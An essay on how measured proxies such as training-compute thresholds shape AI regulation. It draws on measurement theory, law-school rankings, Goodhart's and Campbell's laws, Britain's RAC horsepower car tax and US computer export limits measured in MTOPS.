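# How the units chosen to measure AI capability shape what gets governed

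## What it means to govern by a measured number

Much of the regulation of advanced AI applies only to systems that exceed some measured quantity. This is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as a multiplication. Other rules and proposals refer to how a system performs compared with people, or to the length of the tasks it can complete. The choice of unit does much to determine which systems a rule covers, and developers also know the unit and can plan around it.

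California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Suppose that one company trains a model with 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP and a competitor trains another with 0.98 × 10^26. The difference is about 4%, or three to four days of a three-month training run. The two models pass the same exams, write equally good code and would be about equally useful to someone planning an attack. The law requires the first company to publish a report on its model when it releases it and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, but imposes neither duty on the competitor for its model.

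California's legislators worried about what the most able models might do, or help people do, but no instrument measures this directly. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) compares the problem to one in psychology, where researchers cannot observe intelligence and have to infer it from answers to test items. With AI, the evidence comes from benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), usage logs and user surveys. A legislature in this position uses a proxy, a quantity it can measure in place of one it cannot. When a law, a contract or a company policy attaches a duty or a permission to that quantity, it becomes a governance anchor. The value at which the duty begins, in California's case 10^26 FLOP, is the threshold.

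Any threshold on a proxy produces two kinds of error, because some harmless systems land above the line and some harmful ones land below it. Imagine twenty models, five of them dangerous, ranked by training compute. With a low line, the law covers ten models, four dangerous and six harmless, and one dangerous model falls below the line. If the legislature raises the line to spare the harmless models, the law covers only three, two dangerous and one harmless, and three dangerous models now fall below. Moving the line reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a proxy that tracks danger more closely reduces both. Disputes about where to put the line are therefore often about how much harm each error does. Covering a harmless model does little harm if the law only requires a report, but a great deal if it imposes a ban.

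### Putting unlike things on one scale

People need a common scale before they can draw a line between things. *Commensuration as a Social Process*, by the sociologists Espeland and Stevens (1998), examines how people make such scales. It defines commensuration as comparing different things by a common metric, which turns differences of kind into differences of amount, as prices and exam grades do. The paper analyses commensuration as a form of power and asks what is at stake when people call something incommensurable. Wendy Espeland had studied such a case in Arizona, where the Yavapai community at Fort McDowell opposed a dam that would have flooded its land. Residents rejected the premise that any sum of money could be equivalent to the land, and with it the planners' whole method of comparing options.

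The same difficulty can be stated mathematically. Perrier draws on the representational theory of measurement, which treats measuring as assigning numbers to things in a way that preserves the relations between those things. If model A is at least as capable as model B, then A's number must be at least as large as B's. Such a scale exists only if every pair of models can be compared and the relation is transitive (if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C). If one model is better at chemistry and another is better at programming, neither can be ranked as more capable until someone decides how much chemistry is worth how much programming. Any single capability score, however precise, depends on such a decision.

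Training compute avoids the problem in one respect, because operations add up, so a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP contains exactly twice as many as a run of 10^26. But the problem returns when people treat the count as a measure of what the model can do.

Commensuration also systematically leaves out what is hard to measure. *The Limits of Data* (Nguyen 2024) gives the example of a cost-benefit analysis for a new overpass. Planners can easily produce figures on traffic flow, commuting times and the businesses that a faster road would attract to a downtown, but it is much harder to quantify what the overpass does to the look of the city or to the neighbourhoods it cuts apart. The analysis therefore favours building, even if nobody intended it to. Nguyen argues that data must lose context to be usable anywhere, because a number shared between offices has to mean the same thing to readers who know nothing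 about the place it came from.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to numbers when outsiders do not trust their judgement. This reverses the usual account, in which bureaucrats borrow quantification from the successful natural sciences. Officials who have neither been elected nor inherited their position can be accused of being arbitrary or biased, and they can defend themselves with a calculation that a stranger could repeat. One of Porter's main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. In 1936 Congress required that the benefits of flood-control projects exceed their costs. The Corps's economics stayed fairly loose until strong opponents, including railways, electric utilities and rival federal agencies, began to attack its figures. The rules of calculation then became stricter and more uniform.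 French state engineers knew much the same economics, but they belonged to an elite body whose authority few people challenged, and they left far more to discretion.

Philosophers of science have objected that Porter draws the contrast between numbers and judgement too sharply. When regulators use scientific evidence, experts argue about which studies to trust and how far to extrapolate from them, and their judgement shapes the final figure. This objection seems right, and it also applies to compute thresholds. Although counting operations is impersonal, someone had to choose 10^26 operations as the threshold.

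### What a ranking did to American law schools

Porter's officials adopt numbers to satisfy outsiders. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by Espeland and another sociologist, Michael Sauder, examines what happens afterwards to those being measured. Its subject is reactivity, the way people or organisations change their behaviour because they are being measured. Methodologists had mostly treated reactivity as a nuisance that spoils data.

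Espeland and Sauder examined the annual ranking of law schools in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. In the years they studied, reputation surveys of academics, lawyers and judges made up 40% of a school's score. Selectivity, mainly the test scores and grades of entering students, made up 25%, graduates' employment 20%, and faculty and other resources 15%. Espeland and Sauder held long, open-ended interviews with more than a hundred deans, other administrators and professors, at both high- and low-ranked schools, and asked how the rankings had affected their work. They also held short interviews with prospective students, observed professional meetings, and read schools' promotional material and the online forums where applicants shared information.

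They trace the changes to two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for a belief that makes itself true, as when a rumour that a bank is failing starts the run that ruins it. Two law schools may differ by a trivial amount, but applicants choose the one with the better rank, its entering test scores rise, and by next year the difference is real. The reputation surveys work similarly. They cover well over a hundred law schools, and hardly any respondent knows them all, so many rely on what they remember of a school's standing, including last year's ranking. University leaders also consider rank when they allocate money, and schools gradually change to fit the ranking formula.

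The other mechanism is commensuration. The ranking put different sorts of law school on one list, so that a school training local practitioners in evening classes simply ranked below a school producing law professors. Raw scores in the middle of the list were so close that a tiny change could move a school many places, and deans had to explain any fall to alumni and trustees. Spending on anything the formula omitted became harder to defend in budget meetings.

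Schools moved resources first. They shifted scholarship money from applicants who needed it to applicants with high test scores, and spent heavily on glossy brochures for the people who filled in the reputation surveys. Jobs changed as well. Admissions officers gave test scores more weight against the rest of an applicant's file, and careers staff spent hours tracking down graduates to record that they had work, hours they would otherwise have spent advising students. Then there was gaming, which means improving a score without improving what the score should track. Some schools placed students with weak test scores in part-time programmes that the formula left out. Some hired their own unemployed graduates for short spells around the date of the employment count. Some asked professors to take leave in spring, because the ratio of students to faculty used autumn figures. (AI developers have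 found comparable openings in public leaderboards.)

The evidence is mostly testimony from people with reasons to resent the ranking, and there is no group of unranked law schools to compare against. Interviews like these are much better at showing how an effect comes about than how large it is. Sauder and Ryon Lancaster had addressed size in a statistical study published the year before, which found that a change in a school's rank affected the number and quality of its later applicants. That at least supports the first step in the prophecy.

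### Goodhart and Campbell

Two maxims from the 1970s cover similar ground, and people now quote them almost interchangeably. They came from different troubles.

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when he wrote *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975), about British banks. In 1971 the authorities had given up direct ceilings on bank lending and tried instead to control the growth of money through interest rates. Studies of earlier decades had found a fairly stable relation between the stock of money, national income and interest rates, so a given rise in rates should have slowed the growth of money by a predictable amount. Without the ceilings, however, banks competed for large deposits and raised the interest they paid on them as other rates went up, so higher rates no longer drew money out of the banks as before. The money stock grew much faster than the equations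 implied. Goodhart called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy", and concluded that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when the authorities use it to control the economy. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

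The American psychologist Donald Campbell studied how to evaluate social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more a social indicator is used in decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and that the indicator then distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, schools in Texarkana paid a contractor according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractor taught the answers to test items. In another, police forces judged detectives by clearance rates, the share of reported crimes they had solved, and detectives could raise the rate by offering leniency to burglars who confessed to many other burglaries.

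Campbell also cited President Nixon's campaign against crime, which lowered recorded crime largely because officers recorded offences as less serious ones. David Seidman and Michael Couzens had studied the figures for Washington, D.C. The national crime index of the time counted a theft only if the goods were worth $50 or more. After a new police chief made clear to commanders that they had to reduce crime, officers valued a smaller share of thefts at $50 or more, and the distortion was concentrated just below that threshold.

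The difference between the two maxims matters for AI. Campbell describes people corrupting a figure. In Goodhart's case, the figures could all be accurate, but a relation that had held for years stopped holding as banks pursued ordinary business under new conditions. A compute threshold could fail either way. A developer might undercount its operations, or it might find an honest way to get the same ability from fewer operations. In the second case, the count would still be correct, but a regulator could infer less about the model from it than before.

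### Whether a number measures what its users think

The property at risk here is what testing specialists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The "construct" is the thing nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, creditworthiness or danger.

*Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) gives the example of software that helps a company decide whom to hire or promote. The company wants to know about "employee quality", but the developers have no data on that, so they use a person's average salary over the last three years instead. Women and members of some racial groups have on average been paid less, so the software scores them as worse employees even if it calculates the average correctly. The harm comes from the mismatch between the construct, employee quality, and the salary data that stands in for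 it.

Jacobs distinguishes two ways of examining such a mismatch. Content validity concerns whether people agree on what the construct is and whether the measure covers all of it. Consequential validity, an idea from Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service, concerns what the measure does once people use it. For example, a firm that promotes people based on past salary raises their salaries, and the next round of data then appears to confirm that the method works. Messick's colleagues in education called what Campbell saw in Texarkana "washback".

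Training compute has poor content validity as a measure of danger. People who worry about dangerous AI have several things in mind, including help with biological weapons, attacks on computer systems and models that escape human control, and a count of operations doesn't distinguish between them. Defenders of the measure can concede this, because they usually present it as a workable way to decide whose models deserve a closer look rather than as a good measure of danger.

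### The case for a crude number

Jacobs mainly objects to decisions that nobody sees, such as the choice to use past salary, which is buried in software. A threshold in a statute is at least public, so opponents can challenge it.

A numerical threshold is also predictable. A developer can work out before spending any money whether a training run will cross it. For example, 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the dates of the run can do the same sum afterwards. A law covering any model "posing an unreasonable risk" would come nearer to what legislators care about, but every developer would need a lawyer's opinion on whether it applied. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow set out the economics of this choice in 1992. Precise rules cost more to write, because someone has to settle their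 content in advance, but less to follow and enforce. Vague standards defer that cost until a court or an official has to apply them. Kaplow's analysis favours rules where the same situation comes up often. This consideration is weaker for frontier models, which only a few companies build, than for speeding drivers.

Discretion also has risks. An official who decides case by case can spare a favoured company or pursue a disliked one, and companies can lobby the official in private. A fixed number leaves less to lobby about once it is law. Porter, who is wary of putting too much faith in statistics, says in the Triple Canopy interview *the greatest number* that rule-bound rigour blocks special treatment and enforces a kind of equality. Perrier goes further and argues that without robust measures oversight is "haphazard at best". But Perrier's licensing thresholds would rest on validated measures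 like those in other safety-critical industries, so the argument only partly supports using the crude measures available now.

Law school rankings are also an imperfect guide to how developers will respond to a threshold. Every place in a ranking counts, so every school has a reason to raise its score every year. A threshold gives developers far above or below it no reason to change anything, so the reaction is likely to concentrate near the line, as it did with the $50 thefts. Some of the schools' tricks also have no obvious equivalent for developers. A school can improve its employment figure with a few temporary jobs, but a developer that wants to report fewer operations has to perform fewer or lie.

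Sauder and Espeland compared law schools with business schools, which several publications rank by different formulas. A business school dean who did badly in one ranking could usually point to another, and no single ranking influenced business schools as much as *U.S. News* influenced law schools. A regulator who followed that example would track several quantities at once, which would make each less worth gaming. But developers could no longer find out whether the law applies to them by doing a single multiplication.

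## Horsepower: from a sales comparison to a tax base, 1780s to 1940s

Horsepower began as a way to sell steam engines, and for almost forty years it was the basis of Britain's tax on cars. It is a useful comparison for compute thresholds because its whole history is documented, from the first calculation to the repeal of the tax.

James Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton sold engines that burned much less coal than Thomas Newcomen's older design. At first they charged a royalty of a third of what the customer saved on coal. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series on the history of technology, points out that this didn't suit potential customers who used horses, because they had no coal-burning engine to replace. As early as June 1775, according to The Hopkin Thomas Project, Samuel Rowe of Macclesfield asked for an engine to turn a silk mill that horses were then driving. Boulton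 replied that the firm had an engine that could turn a wheel, but that he couldn't yet be very precise about it. By 1781 he was writing that people in London, Manchester and Birmingham were "steam mill mad", according to Adam Matthew Publications' *Industrial Revolution*, a guide to the firm's archive.

Engine builders had compared engines with horses before Watt did. In 1702 Thomas Savery wrote that an engine doing the work of two horses could replace ten or twelve, because a mine owner had to keep that many to have two always at work. The number of horses an engine equaled therefore depended on whether the builder counted all the horses kept or, as Watt did, only those working at one time. Counting all of them made the number five or six times higher.

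### Where 33,000 came from

The calculation usually attributed to Watt starts with a horse turning a mill by walking in a circle with a radius of 12 feet. The horse goes round 144 times an hour, or 2.4 times a minute. Each circuit is about 75.4 feet, so the horse walks about 181 feet a minute. If it pulls with a force of 180 pounds, it does 180 × 181, or about 32,600, foot-pounds of work a minute. (A foot-pound is the work of lifting one pound by one foot.) Watt rounded this to 33,000.

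*Engineering in History* (1956), a textbook by Richard Kirby and colleagues, gives a slightly different account, in which Watt found by experiment in 1782 that a brewery horse could produce 32,400 foot-pounds a minute, and he and Boulton settled on 33,000 the next year. The two versions are close, since a pull of 180 pounds at exactly 180 feet a minute gives 32,400. EngineLabs' *Why Do We Measure Engines Against The Power Of Horses?* notes that nobody knows how Watt arrived at 180 pounds, and the result depends on it as much as on the walking speed. Other engineers' figures ranged from John Smeaton's estimate of about 22,900 foot-pounds a minute to the 44,000 John Desaguliers had suggested, and Thomas Tredgold later proposed 27,500. In a popular story that is probably only a legend, a brewer demanded an engine to match his strongest horse and drove the animal to its limit to set the standard.

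Watt's number describes a working horse fairly well. *Horse Power* (Jedele, 2022), an article for the Henry Ford museum, puts a horse's average output over a ten-hour day at close to one horsepower, though a horse can reach 12 to 15 for a few seconds. Nineteenth-century American farmers found that a steam engine rated at ten horsepower drove the same machine as a two-horse treadmill, and some counted three engine horsepower as equal to one horse. Jedele says the gap arose partly because makers rated engines at their ideal speed and didn't subtract the power lost before it reached the farm machine.

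For Boulton and Watt, the exact figure mattered less than having one that both sides accepted. They came to charge many customers a fixed sum based on the engine's horsepower instead of a share of coal savings. In a 1797 contract transcribed by History of Information, they also guaranteed an engine's power by the weight it could lift, 66,000 pounds, which is twice 33,000. By then, private contracts were using horsepower to set their terms, more than a century before tax law did.

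### Three horsepowers for one engine

Watt's figure defined the unit, but builders and buyers also needed a way to work out how many horsepower a particular engine had. The early rule used the engine's dimensions. The force on a piston is the steam pressure multiplied by the piston's area, and the force multiplied by the distance the piston travels in a minute gives the work done. Engineers took the pressure to be 7 pounds per square inch, which gave:

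nominal horsepower = 7 × piston area (square inches) × piston speed (feet per minute) ÷ 33,000

An engine with a piston 50 inches across (an area of about 1,963 square inches) moving at 200 feet a minute had about 83 nominal horsepower. For paddle steamers the Admiralty didn't measure the piston speed either, but calculated it from the length of the stroke (how far the piston moves in one direction), so a clerk could rate a ship's engine from the drawings.

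Then boilers improved. At 21 pounds per square inch the same piston does three times the work, or six times if it also moves twice as fast, but its rating under the old assumptions remains 83. The engines of HMS Dee, a paddle steamer launched in 1832, had 200 nominal horsepower and developed 272. By 1867, when the ironclad HMS Penelope was launched, nominal horsepower mostly reflected the size of the cylinders, and the ship's engines had 600 nominal horsepower but developed 4,703.

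The figures of 272 and 4,703 are indicated horsepower. Engineers obtained it with an indicator, an instrument that traces the pressure in the cylinder against the position of the piston. The area inside the trace gives the work done in each cycle. Some of that work goes into overcoming friction between the engine's moving parts. To measure the power that reaches the output shaft, an engineer puts a brake on the shaft and measures its turning force and speed, which gives brake horsepower. One engine could therefore have three quite different horsepower figures even if everyone reported honestly, because two came from measuring the running engine and the third came from a formula with old assumptions built in. The British government also chose a formula when it wanted to tax cars by horsepower.

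### A tax on the width of the cylinder

The Royal Automobile Club (RAC), the main organisation of British motorists, devised its formula in 1906:

horsepower = D² × N ÷ 2.5

Here D is the bore, the inside diameter of a cylinder in inches, and N is the number of cylinders. Much as nominal horsepower did, the formula relies on assumed values, in this case an average pressure of 90 pounds per square inch, a piston speed of 1,000 feet a minute and a loss of a quarter of the power to friction. Because each piston in most car engines delivers power on only one stroke in four, these values give about 0.4 × D² horsepower per cylinder, or D² ÷ 2.5. The length of the stroke does not appear in the formula because the assumed piston speed fixes how far the piston travels in a minute, so a longer stroke just means fewer strokes.

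In his history of the tax (*Automotive History Review*, 2015), Anders Clausager suggests a simpler reason for leaving out the stroke. Most British engines of the time had a stroke about as long as the bore was wide. In 1907 the stroke averaged 1.12 times the bore, so anyone who knew the bore could guess the stroke.

By Clausager's account, the formula was originally meant to help buyers compare cars in catalogues. The parliamentary record, Hansard (1947), has a different account from Sir Peter Bennett, an MP whose companies supplied parts to carmakers, who said in a Commons debate that it came from the handicapping of motor races. David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, wanted motorists to pay for the roads they were wearing out, and they had little reason to object to a formula from their own club. His 1909 budget used it to tax cars in bands. Grace's Guide's *1910* lists the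 lowest rates as two guineas a year up to 6.5 horsepower, three up to 12 and four up to 16. (A guinea was £1.05.) From 1920 owners paid £1 for each horsepower, with a minimum of £6, and any fraction above a tenth counted as a whole horsepower.

Two four-cylinder engines with the same 2.5-inch bore are taxed equally, even if one has a stroke of 2.5 inches and the other a stroke of 4 inches. The formula gives 2.5² × 4 ÷ 2.5 = 10 horsepower for each, so each owner pays £10 a year. But an engine's capacity, the volume that its pistons sweep, also depends on the stroke. The first engine has a capacity of about 800 cubic centimetres (cc), and the second has about 1,290 cc, or 60% more.

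British manufacturers quickly saw this. Wolseley's 16-horsepower model of 1906 had a bore and stroke of four inches each, which made it 25.6 horsepower under the formula. After the 1909 budget, the company brought out a car with a narrower bore and a stroke 1.44 times the bore, rated at 15.5 horsepower, just inside the four-guinea band. The average ratio of stroke to bore in British engines rose from 1.12 in 1907 to 1.37 in 1911 and 1.52 in 1924. Bennett recalled that designers produced an 11.9-horsepower engine to stay under 12 and a 9.5 to stay under 10.

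Meanwhile the assumptions went out of date, as they had for steamships. Engines ran faster and at higher pressures, and by 1935 the Standard Flying Twelve, taxed at 12 horsepower, developed 44 brake horsepower. "Twelve" by then named a tax class. Motorists compared "Eights" with "Tens", and there was some snobbery about being able to afford the larger number.

### What the tax did, and what else was going on

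There is good evidence that the tax changed the shape of engines. Clausager compared small engines on sale in 1938 and 1939 and found that the stroke averaged 1.56 times the bore in thirteen British engines and 1.19 times in sixteen from continental Europe. Engines with valves above the cylinder could make the most of the higher compression that better fuel allowed, but a narrow bore leaves less room for those valves. By 1939 only two of Britain's six big makers, Morris and Vauxhall, had adopted them for most or all of their cars. A long stroke also makes the piston travel faster at a given engine speed, which wears the engine out sooner. The original Volkswagen, with a capacity of 985 cc, would have been taxed in Britain on 13 horsepower, while British cars with engines of that size were usually rated at 8.

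Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tax. Long strokes were common outside Britain in the early 1920s, and German designers had a separate reason to abandon them because the new motorways required engines that could run fast for hours. But British designers also returned to squarer engines after the tax ended. *A Review Contemporary British Passenger Car Engines*, written after the change, describes cylinder proportions approaching square and reports that many designers had considered the formula a millstone.

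Historians disagree more about whether the tax also made British cars small. Roy Church called the idea that it created the interwar light car "without foundation", and said that French and German makers were building similar engines without a tax. William Plowden thought that by 1920 the tax was basic to the industry's whole strategy. George Maxcy and Aubrey Silberston took a position in between. Clausager replies to Church that France and Germany did tax cars by engine capacity in the 1920s, and adds that neither Church nor Plowden considered the effect of the 1909 bands. The Morris Cowley's success gives Plowden some support. After 1920 this 12-horsepower car overtook the 23-horsepower Ford Model T as Britain's most popular car, although the Morris cost more to buy.

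Other factors also favoured small cars. Petrol was expensive, insurers often charged by horsepower, and a duty of a third on imported cars kept most American models out. The swing to the smallest cars between 1929 and 1932 came during the Depression. Maxcy and Silberston calculated that, at the lower tax rate of the late 1930s, running a Twelve instead of an Eight cost only £3 a year more in tax. That mattered to a man earning £4 or £5 a week who had bought his car second-hand for £50, but it was only one of his considerations. Germany had no annual car tax after 1933 and still built mostly small cars. It seems likely that the tax reinforced a preference for small cars that incomes and fuel prices would have produced anyway, but was largely responsible for the narrow bores.

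The argument that finally ended the tax was that it damaged exports. In 1929, according to *Manufacturers Lay Troubles Before Minister*, a newspaper report of the time, a deputation led by Sir Herbert Austin asked the government to abolish it for that reason, but to keep the tariff on foreign cars. Buyers in Australia or South Africa supposedly wanted big engines, which British firms could not build cheaply because so few people at home would pay the tax on them. Firms also had to offer a model for every tax class. Morris had eight in 1936, from 8 to 25 horsepower. In the season when Chevrolet built over a million cars with one type of engine, an American could buy a large Chevrolet for about the price of a small British ten-horsepower car.

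The British industry did better abroad than its critics claimed. Between 1934 and 1938 it exported 18.5% of its cars, against 5.9% for the American industry, although the Americans sold nearly three times as many abroad. An MP told the Commons in 1947 that on a visit to Australia and New Zealand in 1938 he "could not find a British car on the roads", but from 1934 to 1939 the British share of the market rose from 28% to 41.5% in Australia and from 45% to 59% in New Zealand. Lower tariffs within the Empire helped, though the British share fell in South Africa and India. The export argument had a small test in 1934, when the government cut the tax from £1 to 15 shillings per horsepower, partly to encourage exports. In 1939 a new Chancellor, Sir John Simon, told Parliament that the hoped-for exports of powerful cars had not materialised, and he raised the rate to 25 shillings to help pay for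 rearmament. The 1934 cut, a quarter of the tax, was perhaps too small to make manufacturers retool.

### How the tax ended

After the Second World War Britain badly needed foreign currency, and the government accepted the export argument. Its first remedy was to tax capacity at £1 per 100 cc, so the tax once again depended on stroke as well as bore. The tax on the two engines in the example would have been roughly £8 and £13. The change took effect for new cars in January 1947 and satisfied hardly anyone, because it removed the reward for a narrow bore but still penalised large engines. In April Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor, complained that the manufacturers had asked for the change and "now seem to have changed their minds once more" (Hansard, 1947).

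In June, Christopher Shawcross, another MP, described the old system as "innumerable pigeon holes" into which makers had fitted their cars, instead of building the car most worth having. Dalton agreed to separate design from taxation altogether. From January 1948, the tax on every new car would be a flat £10 a year. *Time's Autos Shift into High* reported that the Nuffield organisation, which made Morris cars, would cut its range from 24 models to 12.

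To recover the lost revenue, Dalton doubled the purchase tax on cars priced at £1,000 or more, and within weeks some were on sale at £999. "Wherever you draw a line," he told the Commons in July, "there will be somebody rather near it" (Hansard, 1947). Older cars stayed on the horsepower tax. In 1949 an MP complained that the owner of an old Ten paid £12 10s while the owner of a new car with twice the horsepower paid £10 (Hansard, 1949). Carmakers also kept building long-stroke engines after the horsepower tax, which had encouraged them, stopped applying to new cars. Jaguar's best-known engine of the 1950s still had a stroke nearly 1.3 times its bore.

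### How far the comparison with AI goes

Watt's customers knew what a horse could do, so he used horses to describe the power of an unfamiliar machine. Evaluators now do something similar when they rate AI systems by the time a skilled person would need for the same task. Both comparisons depend on which worker is chosen and under what conditions. A horse produces one horsepower over a day but about fifteen in a short burst, and Savery's comparison depended on whether he counted only the horses working at one time or all the horses kept for the job.

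The way the formula aged applies more directly to AI. D² × N ÷ 2.5 was a fair estimate of power only while engines ran at about the pressures and speeds of 1906. A compute threshold also becomes a worse measure of capability as developers learn to get more from each operation, which is the kind of failure Goodhart described. The long-stroke engine also shows reactivity. Designers lengthened the stroke because it wasn't taxed, and a developer near a compute threshold could spend more on better data, or on computation after training if the law doesn't count it. But the tax probably distorted design more than a single threshold would, since from 1920 almost every extra horsepower cost money.

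The comparison with AI breaks down because mechanical power is a single physical quantity. Anyone who doubted an engine's RAC rating could test the engine on a brake and measure how far off the rating was. The result held for every use of the engine, because gears can trade speed for force with little loss. Skill at chemistry cannot be converted into skill at programming in this way. If AI capability is several abilities that do not always rise together, there may be no equivalent of brake horsepower against which to check a count of operations.

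The tax could also tolerate a poor measure better than an AI safety rule can, since a safety rule raises no revenue to make up for the models it misses. Lloyd George wanted people who could afford cars to pay for the roads, and cylinder width served as a proxy for power, and power as a rough proxy for wealth. When designers narrowed the bore, engines got worse, but the Treasury still collected its revenue, and successive Chancellors kept the tax for that reason.

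## Computer speed as the unit of export control, 1990s to 2026

Unlike the horsepower tax, an export control on computers fails if the buyer gets the computing power some other way. The United States has limited computer exports based on calculating speed since the early 1990s, and has applied similar limits to AI chips since 2022. It kept its first unit for computers for fifteen years but replaced its first unit for AI chips after one.

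### Millions of theoretical operations per second

Governments restrict exports of fast computers because the machines help design nuclear weapons, break codes and manage battlefields. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain that these controls were simple before the 1990s because there were only a few supercomputers in the world and American firms made almost all of them.

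In 1991 the US Commerce Department adopted a measure called composite theoretical performance, stated in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It could be calculated without running the computer, starting from the number of operations a processor could in theory perform each second. Operations on shorter numbers counted for less. An operation on numbers of 32 binary digits (bits), for example, counted two-thirds as much as one on 64-bit numbers. Further factors then combined the scores of all the processors in the machine. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), published by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, says that such a rating has to be a single number that is easy to work out, independent of software, and open to government audit.

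Until September 1993 the department restricted exports of anything above 12.5 MTOPS, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993), and it applied stricter rules to supercomputers, defined as machines of 195 MTOPS or more. The Clinton administration wanted to raise the supercomputer threshold to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan, the other main manufacturer, protested and would accept only 1,500, which the United States also adopted in 1994. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. There was none for Western Europe and Japan, while Iran and Iraq could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India, Israel and some fifty others formed "tier 3", where military buyers had a lower limit than civilian ones.

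Ordinary computers soon passed each of these limits. The Bureau of Export Administration, as the Commerce bureau was then called, told Congress in 1997 that many if not most personal computers exceeded 195 MTOPS. At least one company was planning laptops of 2,000 MTOPS, the limit for military buyers in China. In 1999 the rules covered Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes how the company used this in its advertising. That August the Bureau of Export Administration (1999) raised the 2,000 MTOPS limit to 6,500.

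The Department of Commerce's *High Performance Computers* (2002) explains that officials set the threshold just above what a risky buyer could easily get from suppliers outside the United States. In August 2000 they chose 28,000 MTOPS because they expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 to be common early the next year. In January 2002 they raised the threshold to 190,000 because they expected ten manufacturers to sell servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, contacted all ten, and its *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only Unisys was making such a server.

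The table lists the limits in order. The 1996 to 2002 limits are for tier 3, and the last row uses the unit that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

| Date | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS (definition of a supercomputer) | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS (definition of a supercomputer) | Bureau of Export Administration |
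| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Bureau of Export Administration |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian | Department of Commerce |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Department of Commerce |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Department of Commerce |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | GAO |
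| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | Bureau of Industry and Security |

The rise from 195 to 190,000 was nearly a thousandfold in about eight years from the first change, or a doubling roughly every ten months. In 1997 officials estimated that a chip's capability doubled every eighteen months. Part of the difference between these rates must come from the machines officials used as a reference, which went from desktop computers to servers with eight processors and then 32.

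The limit had by then lost most of its connection with military use. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the US Defense Department's own computing needs, and the Cray supercomputer that helped design the F-22 fighter was rated at only 958 MTOPS. Officials had argued in the 1997 testimony that below 7,000 MTOPS a computer's speed made little difference to weapons design, and that a limit low enough to matter would cover the computers in a corner shop. They also worried about trade, and in July 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration estimated that unchanged controls could cost nearly $4 billion in sales over four years. Officials also said the technology was uncontrollable, but GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford study behind the 1996 limits lacked evidence for that conclusion.

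### Clusters of cheap computers

A buyer who couldn't import one fast computer could link many slow ones. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system "ineffective" for this reason. People had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, when the limit for China was 28,000. Lawrence Livermore, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, estimated that linking computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost. The necessary software was widely available, some of it free on the internet.

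Clusters were less useful than their ratings suggest, though. According to the Livermore analysis, they reached up to about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel machines. Other specialists said that some problems could not be divided among separate computers, and a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine. The existence of a 70,000-MTOPS cluster therefore proved that the 28,000-MTOPS limit no longer measured how much computing a country could get, but not that the limit was pointless.

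MTOPS was also a poor measure of single machines, because it ignored how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory and exchange it with other processors. By 1997 experts were finding that the rating and the actual performance of delivered systems differed by up to a factor of two. GAO reviewed several alternatives, none of which dealt with clusters. Counting processors would have been simpler, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. Results from a standard test program such as Linpack, which times a computer on a large set of equations, changed with the operating system, and some manufacturers warned that designers would find ways around any test. Tying the limit to the published list of the world's 500 fastest computers would have made it rise automatically.

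### The 2006 formula

The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, the precision most scientific simulation needs. The exporter multiplies each processor's peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors (those built to apply one operation to many numbers at once) and by 0.3 for all others, then adds the results. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second.

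An AMD Opteron processor running at 2.6 billion cycles a second and completing two operations per cycle performs 0.0052 trillion operations a second. Multiplying that by 0.3 gives a rating of 0.00156 WT. The Cray XT3 connected these processors with a specially designed network, so the exporter had to add up their ratings, and a machine with 1,024 of them came to 1.6 WT, twice the limit. But if a customer bought servers with four of these processors each and connected them by Ethernet, the ordinary office network, only one server counted, so a cluster of any size rated 0.00624 WT.

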